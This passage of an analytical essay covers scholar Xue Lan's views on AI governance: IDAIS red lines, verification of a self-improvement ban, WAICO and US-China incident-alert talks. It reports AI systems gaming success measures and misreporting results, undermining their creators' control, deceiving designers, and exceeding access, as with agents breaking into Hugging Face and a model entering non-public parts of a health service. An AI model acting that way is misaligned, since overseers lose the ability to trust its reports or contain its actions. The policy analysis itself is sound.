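The automatic rules are meant to appeal to people who disagree about the pace of AI, since anyone who expects slow progress also expects few restrictions. For exceptionally capable systems, the paper called on governments to be ready to license development and to halt it if worrying abilities appeared. By signing, Xue endorsed the power to impose a pause, although he avoided the question in his interview. He also endorsed the safety case, which puts the burden of proof on the developer, a duty missing from his definition of agile governance.

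The Chinese translation on Tsinghua's website weakens some of the proposals. It omits the English version's calls for regulators to require companies to report incidents and protect whistleblowers. It also says that regulators can insist on access for auditors, where the English says they "can and should". Nothing suggests that Xue translated it, and the changes may simply be abridgement.

By late 2026, governments and companies had met some of the demands. California passed a frontier AI law in 2025 that requires large developers to report serious incidents and protects whistleblowers. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to evaluate the most capable general-purpose models, and China requires developers to register some models before public release. None of these laws gives outside auditors full access from the start of a model's development.

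Progress on capability triggers has come mainly through companies' own promises. In April 2026, the scientists at the London meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) still wanted a legal agreement on thresholds for dangerous cyber abilities, so that the world would not depend on voluntary commitments alone. Their statement, which Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research published in full, also describes existing safeguards as "far from adequate". The budget demand seems furthest from being met. In Venice in September 2024, the IDAIS scientists said international research funds should eventually reach one third, but the London signatories did not repeat this target.

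### Xue's part in the International Dialogues

IDAIS brings together many of the same people who wrote the *Science* paper. Xue joined after its first meeting, according to the signatory lists that IDAIS published for the first four:

| Meeting | Did Xue sign? | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | No | The need for coordinated global action |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Yes | Five red lines |
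| Venice, September 2024 | Yes | Emergency plans, safety cases and verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Yes | Deception by AI systems |
| London, April 2026 | Unconfirmed | AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, also does not list Xue among the Oxford signatories. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu, but not Xue. He may have been among the many other participants.

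The Beijing meeting produced the list that later ones built on. A red line is a capability or behaviour that developers and states agree no AI system may have or show. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five:

- **Replication or improvement:** No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself, or create systems of similar or greater ability, without explicit human approval and assistance.
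- **Power-seeking:** No AI system should act to increase its power and influence unduly.
- **Weapons:** No AI system should substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- **Cyberattacks:** No AI system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- **Deception:** No AI system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could or would cross the other lines.

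The ban on deception protects the other four, because regulators cannot enforce a limit if a system can hide that it has crossed it. The signatories said that the risks could become catastrophic or even existential "within our lifetimes", which is the closest thing to a timeline for disaster that Xue has endorsed. They presented the list to senior Chinese officials the next day. The organisers said the officials were enthusiastic, but this did not commit them to anything.

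The group worked on enforcement in Venice. Gardels gives its full recommendations in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. The scientists proposed early-warning thresholds, which are ability levels at which a model comes close to a red line. Models below the thresholds would need only limited testing, but for models above them, a state could require independent experts to approve the developer's safety case before further training or release. Futurism objected that the scientists were relatively vague about the exact risks and how they might come about. The reference to the Beijing list partly answers this criticism, although words such as "unduly" and "substantially" still leave much open to interpretation.

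The signatories in Shanghai stated that some AI systems already show the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts. They asked for systems that are safe by design and for "global verifiable red lines", with an international body to coordinate standards and checks. Besides Xue, the signatories included a researcher at Anthropic and the head of the AI institute at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a member of CnAISDA.

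The London group turned to a more immediate danger, predicting that within a year people with very limited resources would gain some cyberattack abilities that only states had possessed. The group mentions loss of control near the end of its statement, as one of the later risks for which the cyber threat should serve as a warning.

### The superintelligence statement

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, made a stronger demand. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build such AI safely and controllably, and strong public support.

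Zeng Yi has named Xue as a signatory, but this is unconfirmed. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter named Bengio and Russell among the prominent supporters, and Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* added Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin as Chinese examples. Neither mentions Xue, but they name only a few of the tens of thousands of signatories, so his absence proves little. Zeng works with Xue on the expert committee and is well placed to know, so Xue probably signed, but Zeng's word is weak support for presenting him as an advocate of a ban. In his own 2026 remarks, Xue does not go as far as calling for a ban, but he does want to avoid the self-improvement that could lead to superintelligence.

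### The comparison with nuclear weapons

In a television conversation in August 2026, Yang Yudong, editor-in-chief of the Chinese business outlet Yicai, asked Xue how to build a brake for a technology that might run out of control. According to Yicai's *AI狂飙，如何踩住“刹车”？* (2026), Xue suggested technical red lines similar to the international safety norms on nuclear non-proliferation.

The Beijing signatories had cited the same precedent, recalling that scientists and governments cooperated during the Cold War to prevent nuclear catastrophe. Gardels compares IDAIS with the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from East and West began meeting in 1957. Pugwash influenced several arms control agreements, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. The precedent is stronger evidence for holding such meetings than for adopting any particular rule on AI.

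Yicai's article also contains a major objection, that people fully understand the consequences of nuclear weapons while much about AI is unknown. This point fits Xue's emphasis on uncertainty, though the article does not attribute it to him. Diplomats negotiating over AI would have to set limits on abilities that nobody has fully observed, and might set them too high or too low.

Two other differences make the task harder. A bomb needs uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can weigh, whereas a thief can copy an AI model like any other file. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also let five states keep their weapons while the others promised not to acquire any, but a red line on self-improvement would have to bind the leading countries above all, because their companies are the most likely to cross it.

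### Testing the ban on self-improvement

The Beijing rule on self-improvement shows how much work is still needed to turn a red line into an enforceable law. It covers the *ability* to improve without human approval and assistance, which is much broader than covering only the act of doing so. A model that can write training code and has access to enough chips may have that ability even if nobody ever uses it.

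"Approval and assistance" is also hard to define. An engineer who reviews every new version before the next round begins would meet the standard, but one who approves a thousand automatic rounds in advance has also given explicit approval, despite losing most of the chances to intervene. Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed the Beijing statement in 2024, and in November 2026 jacquesthibs reported that Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". Whether that crosses the line depends on which decisions the company's engineers would still make.

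Developers would take the first measurements, since the Beijing signatories expect them to show convincingly that their systems won't cross a red line. Xue and his co-authors explained in *Science*, though, that tests can reveal a dangerous ability but can't rule one out, because a model may show it in a slightly different setting or after more training. They therefore wanted large safety margins. Self-improving systems add another problem. Ma Xingjun, who studies them at Fudan University, told Zhang Jing that AI sometimes changed the measure of success and then reported success. Ma considers talk of AI doom exaggerated, so he has no obvious reason to overstate the problem.

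Outsiders would then have to check the developer's results. The Beijing signatories wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability, and international auditors to check each country's rules. In Venice they also proposed software records and mechanisms built into AI chips, and asked for funding to develop and test such methods. Chips are the closest equivalent to uranium because they are physical objects that inspectors can count.

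But computing power alone would soon become a poor guide. If algorithms become 2.5 times more efficient every year, as the *Science* paper estimated, a developer could repeat today's training run after three years with less than a fifteenth of the computing power. Inspectors who watched only the largest data centres would miss it. They also could not tell from the outside whether a person or an AI had designed the run. They would need the company's internal records, which rival states are unlikely to open to each other without strong guarantees of secrecy.

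The penalty for a breach is the weakest part. The Beijing signatories proposed that access to global markets should depend on meeting the shared standards. This could work against a company in a small country, but Xue thinks perhaps only China and the United States have the resources to build the largest models. They are also the world's two largest economies, so other countries would find it costly to shut either out. A trade penalty would also come too late if a system were already improving itself beyond human control.

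Early-warning thresholds offer a better chance, because a government could stop further training while people still controlled the model. The company could lose months of work and perhaps its lead over foreign rivals, so neither Beijing nor Washington is likely to order a stop unless it can trust the other to do the same.

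## International institutions and cooperation between China and the United States

Rival states would need somewhere to build that trust, and Xue thinks no existing institution is adequate. He gave his reasons in *人工智能全球治理的现状与机遇* (2026), an essay on global AI governance that a Shandong news service published on 8 October. In his view, governments had stopped debating whether to govern AI and were now competing over who would write the rules and how to implement them.

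### Many institutions, none in charge

Xue's account of AI governance fits what scholars of international relations call a "regime complex", in which several overlapping bodies deal with one issue and none is in charge. The United Nations has the broadest legitimacy and is good at hearing all sides, but it lacks the resources to carry out its decisions, and he doubts that its strict procedures can keep up with the technology. The AI summits that began at Bletchley Park set agendas but don't bind anyone, including the 89 countries that signed the declaration in Delhi in February 2026. Companies that regulate themselves can adapt quickly but don't answer to the public. Xue wants a middle layer with both legitimacy and the ability to act.

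He also complains that safety institutes are divided into blocs. He calls the international network of institutes exclusive and notes that India is preparing a separate network for the Global South. Politics only partly explains this division, since China had no such institute when the network first met.

Xue blames much of the division on "technologically leading countries", by which he plainly means the United States. He accuses them of using export controls against rivals and selling complete packages of AI technology that make other countries dependent. He also criticises the European Union for postponing its rules on high-risk AI under pressure from industry. In explaining the division, he doesn't mention any contribution by China.

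### Xue's division of labour

Xue does not expect one organisation to govern AI. He would divide the work by subject:

- The United Nations would concentrate on capacity building, which means helping countries acquire the skills and technology to use AI.
- International standards bodies and national research institutes would handle technical standards and safety tests.
- China and the United States, or small groups of countries, would negotiate the most sensitive matters.

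The layers would need what Xue calls "interface rules", and he warns that without them the layers would only make the fragmentation worse. He asks, but does not answer, how the UN would recognise a testing standard written by a standards body and how an agreement between great powers would become a rule for everyone else.

Xue's plan gives some of the same work to more than one institution. He assigns capacity building to the UN and safety tests to the standards bodies, but he also proposes both as starting points for the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China initiated and launched in Shanghai in July 2026. WAICO could support the other bodies' work, or it could become one more institution with its own tests and training courses.

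### One model, two test results

Xue's most practical proposal is that countries recognise each other's safety tests, but the results can be hard to compare. Suppose a Chinese company offers a model to hospitals in Kenya, and the health ministry wants to know whether it could help someone make a dangerous virus. A Chinese laboratory asks the model 100 dangerous questions, once each, and it refuses 97. A British laboratory lets its testers rephrase the questions and try repeatedly, and obtains useful answers to 40. The Chinese laboratory rates the risk as low and the British laboratory rates it as high. The ministry cannot tell whether one laboratory made a mistake or the two ran different tests.

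To recognise each other's results, the laboratories would have to agree on the model version, the questions, the number of attempts and the score that counts as dangerous. Each could then repeat a sample of the other's work. If the results matched, Kenya could rely on either report, and the company would not need to repeat the whole process. An interface rule might require UN programmes to accept any report produced by the agreed method, which would help countries without their own laboratory.

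The main obstacle is that the test questions need to be secret. Developers who see them can train a model to pass, and questions about weapons are dangerous in themselves. The laboratories could keep some questions private, but each would then have to trust tests it could not fully inspect.

Xue thinks test recognition has the most international agreement of any area and that its political sensitivity is manageable. That seems right for tests of a medical chatbot's errors but optimistic for tests involving cyberattacks, because these can reveal what a state knows about attacking and defending computer systems. Yet cyberattacks are the main reason he considers the work urgent. He cites the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to find software vulnerabilities on a large scale, and calls the shortage of shared tests a matter of survival.

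### WAICO and China's official plans

Twenty-nine countries, most of them from the Global South, founded WAICO, and eight more had joined by the time of Xue's essay. In his July interview with *People's Daily*, which Pekingnology translated, he called it a "complete misconception" that WAICO might replace the UN in some areas. He said the UN has 193 member states and can put moral pressure on a country that ignores its decisions, while WAICO would turn ideas into concrete action.

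Xiao Qian, Xue's deputy at I-AIIG, reported in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that some US policy circles instead regarded WAICO as China's response to Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on the supply chains for chips and AI. WAICO's membership will be better evidence of whether they are right than Xue's assurances. Its standards would apply to the most powerful American models only if the US government or the companies developing those models chose to accept them.

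Most of Xue's aims match official policy. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 called for a stronger voice for developing countries, testing based on levels of risk, and discussions within the UN about an international AI institution. The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 added proposals on open-source communities and on sharing information about safety risks. According to Xiao, Xi Jinping devoted one of the four main parts of his July 2026 speech to safety and called AI "a trusted tool for humanity". Xue praises the speech for offering a complete framework.

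Xue goes beyond the official plans mainly in the mechanisms he proposes. He wants WAICO's first working groups to deal with AI-designed weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure and loss of control. He also wants to protect scientific exchanges from geopolitics, and his interface rules have no real counterpart in the official plans. He is more openly doubtful about the UN's capacity than officials usually are, though he still calls it the main channel.

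### The AI divide and open models

The AI divide is the gap between the few countries and companies that hold advanced AI and everyone else. Xue thinks it concerns language and culture as well as computing power. Developers train the leading models mostly on English and a few other languages, so other societies risk having outsiders define them. He sees the demand for "sovereign AI", which a country controls itself, as a defence against technological colonialism.

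His remedy relies heavily on open models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), as DeepSeek did with R1. Anyone with suitable computers can then run the model and adapt it to a local language. Xue wants WAICO to offer large-scale training in using open models, building on the worldwide popularity of Chinese ones. As an example of benefits that people can feel, he mentions Mazu, a Chinese weather-warning system now used in 30 countries.

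The arrangement would also help China. Xue told *People's Daily* that Chinese companies could build AI infrastructure abroad and learn from the applications that other countries developed. A country that runs an open model on its own computers depends less on the supplier than one that rents access. But if a Chinese company also builds and maintains the country's data centre, the country may be nearly as dependent as it would be under the American packages that Xue criticises.

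Misuse is a greater problem. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can block a dangerous user or withdraw the model, but DeepSeek cannot recall copies of R1 that people have already downloaded. Users can also retrain an open model to remove its safeguards. The danger grows as open models improve. Xiao describes Silicon Valley's shock at how close Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came to the leading American models. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

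Open models also help defenders. Xiao writes that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an open Chinese model from Z.ai (Zhipu AI) reportedly helped contain the incident. But a harmful release still can't be reversed. Xue's essay does not address this problem, although he wants the same organisation to spread open models and prevent AI-designed weapons.

The two aims can coexist if developers test each model before publishing its weights and withhold the weights if the model comes close to a dangerous ability. Xue's case for openness is strongest for farming, teaching and translation, which rarely need the most powerful models.

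### The Capitol Hill panel

Xue presented much of this programme to an American audience on Senator Sanders's panel in April 2026. Sources differ on the date because the panel took place on the evening of 29 April in Washington, while Xue and Zeng Yi joined by video at seven in the morning on 30 April, Beijing time.

Xue rejected what he called the "inaccurate narrative" of an AI race between the United States and China. He argued that disruptive innovation could change the industry entirely, so today's leading companies might not stay ahead. He preferred to describe a worldwide competition among companies to make models that are useful, safe and reliable.

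This argument is stronger for companies than for governments. Washington and Beijing both treat AI as a source of national power, and each may race the other even if a French company later overtakes them both. Xue also weakens the argument in his October essay, where he calls China and the United States the only two countries with the full range of AI technology.

His stronger argument was for "safe zones", subjects on which the two countries have common interests despite their rivalry. His main example was safety, because "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe". He said scientists could develop standards and safety technology together. In the version of his answers that Tsinghua University published, he also proposed protocols for emergencies. He named the AI divide as another common interest and called a world in which a few countries and companies hold the most powerful tools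 "frightening".

### What the official talks produced

The governments took up part of this agenda within months. Donald Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to open a dialogue on AI, the first official one since May 2024. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September. Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the two sides had agreed to keep talking and had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threatened national security.

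Trump and Xi approved the idea at their Washington summit later that week. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which use similar wording. The two governments created a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, planned another exchange for November, and agreed to set up "a bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. The American announcement refers to AI as "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for it.

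Xue had expected something close to this. In his essay, he predicted that a notice system for the risks of frontier models would be a priority in the first round, because it was technical enough to avoid politics and could establish basic trust. The essay appeared after the summit, but he apparently wrote it beforehand, since he describes the leaders' meeting as about to take place.

His phrase "risk information" could also cover more than the agreed channel does. A developer might discover in testing that a model can disable a power grid, months before anyone uses it to do so. That discovery would be risk information, but perhaps not yet an incident. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, Abiri (2026) similarly argued in Caixin that notification works only after something has gone wrong, and that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

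Public statements also left open who would staff the channel, which incidents would count and what should follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Without an agreed definition of which incidents count, Washington might reasonably decide either way about telling Beijing, since the incident involved an American model and a foreign government's computers but did no known harm to China.

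Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, wrote in the commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that Chinese negotiators wanted to deal with such questions in November because they had run short of time in September. It listed three subjects for the November dialogue: a common scale of risks, the scope and deadlines of notification, and a greater say for China and other countries. It also called for consequences for a government that failed to report.

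On 10 November, Bessent said he expected China and the United States to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reported this and noted that Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

The known results of the Shenzhen summit on 19 November were narrower. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports only Xi's general appeal to coordinate on safety risks and keep AI under human control. Trump opposed global AI regulation at the same gathering of Pacific leaders, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety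 Coordination* (2026).

It is unclear whether the November exchange took place separately from the summit. On 24 November, Abiri still described it as due that month. The autumn talks produced a regular dialogue and an agreement to build an alert channel, but no published threshold for using the channel and no limit on developing dangerous models.

### The case against cooperation

Sanders's panel met strong opposition in Washington, of which Pekingnology quotes three examples. The *Washington Post* published an editorial titled "Bernie Sanders's AI cooperation fantasy is dangerous". Fox News reported criticism that Sanders was "cozying up" to Chinese AI officials while backing policies that could slow American development. Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard.

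The critics have a serious point about unequal compliance. If both countries promised to delay a dangerous model, American journalists, courts and whistleblowers might expose a company that broke the promise, but a secret Chinese project would be harder to discover. The more honest side could then lose its lead and, with it, the means to defend itself. Bessent used the same reasoning in November, calling an American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

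The *Post* also reported that the two Chinese guests argued for UN involvement in creating guardrails. Xue was less enthusiastic about the UN than this suggests. He counted its new scientific panel and planned dialogue among the efforts that he said were so far fragmented and not effective enough.

Xue answers the critics by proposing to begin with subjects on which neither side gives up much. A country can send an alert about an escaped AI agent without stopping its research, for example. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, likewise suggested starting with technical information that reveals no sensitive details, though he warned that distrust could hold back even that. Talks may also serve American interests directly. Former US officials cited in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) said that talks could give Washington valuable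 insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

The danger of misunderstanding gives both sides another reason to talk. Xiao warns that a government may have little time to tell a technical failure from a deliberate attack, and could retaliate for an accident. She suggests starting with named emergency contacts in each government. In *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* (2026), Brian Wong, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, proposes a joint committee of officials and experts to update tests for power-seeking and other dangerous behaviour.

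Bessent's conduct supports the case for limited talks. By 16 September he was open to discussing "shared risks" with China, according to Curi and Caputo (2026) in *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*. He then led the American side. He still demanded American leadership, but he had accepted that the United States could pursue it while exchanging warnings with its rival. The critics' objection remains strong against promises to limit development, which neither country can yet check.

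### Who decides what counts as a risk

In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, the Chinese critic Dong (2025) asks why experts keep agreeing on shared dangers while their countries go on competing. Dong argues that defining the risk has become part of the competition. In Dong's view, American talk of "frontier models" makes Silicon Valley's companies indispensable to any solution, Europe's emphasis on ethics favours its experience as a regulator, and China's description of AI safety as a "global public good" challenges Western dominance.

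The two governments must decide what counts as a serious incident before either can report one, and this undermines Xue's hope that a notice system can stay out of politics. China might want to include a chatbot that spreads politically destabilising claims, which Washington could regard as protected speech. The United States might want reports on attacks made with open Chinese models, while Beijing might blame the attackers rather than the developer.

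Dong recommends that different systems compete and learn from each other instead of adopting a single global framework. Xue's layers are compatible with this, but to recognize each other's tests, the two countries would still have to agree on each danger being tested. An AI agent copying itself onto another company's servers is a better place to start than "harmful content", because engineers in both countries can check whether the copying happened.

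### Xue's tone in Washington and at home

The remaining doubt is whether a Chinese scholar like Xue can depart from state positions at all. His tone does change with the audience:

| Subject | Capitol Hill, April 2026 | Chinese media, July and October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China's AI rules | Balanced, but with "weaknesses and problems" | No other country guides AI as proactively |
| United States | A partner with common interests | Little reason to expect more from it on global AI initiatives at present |
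| Obstacles to cooperation | Uncertainty, slow governance and geopolitics | Leading countries that use talk of governance to justify technology blockades |
| AI divide | A joint task for both countries | A field for Chinese public goods |
| Xi Jinping | No mention | Praise for his "vision and foresight" |

On 27 April, two days before the panel, *People's Daily* featured Xue in *推动完善人工智能全球治理* (2026), part of a series on studying Xi Jinping Thought. With only two days between them, the change did not come from a gradual hardening of his views. The setting explains some of the difference, since the interviewer asked questions that invited praise of the Party.

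Xue's proposals changed much less than his tone. In Washington he called for safety cooperation and talks between China and the United States, and in October he told Chinese readers that agreement between great powers often forms the basis of global governance. This consistency makes it unlikely that he invented the proposals to please Americans. But official policy also favoured talks throughout 2026, so his consistency does not show that he would defend the proposals if the Party turned against them.

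Chinese scholars have some room to criticise. Xiao wrote in an American magazine that Beijing had not publicly set out a clear agenda for the talks, and a Tsinghua research centre republished the article in Chinese. The criticism was mild and concerned how the government pursues an agreed goal, not the goal itself.

Track II dialogue can be useful within those limits. If Xue repeats a government position, the Americans learn what Beijing may accept, and if he goes further, they learn which ideas its advisers are considering. They should not treat either as a promise. Technical claims are easier to judge, since an American engineer can repeat a Chinese safety test without knowing who approved the Chinese scientist's remarks. Researchers need to meet for that, and Xiao reports that they have fewer and fewer chances to. She wants them to meet online or in third countries so they can disagree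 without risking their careers or future travel.
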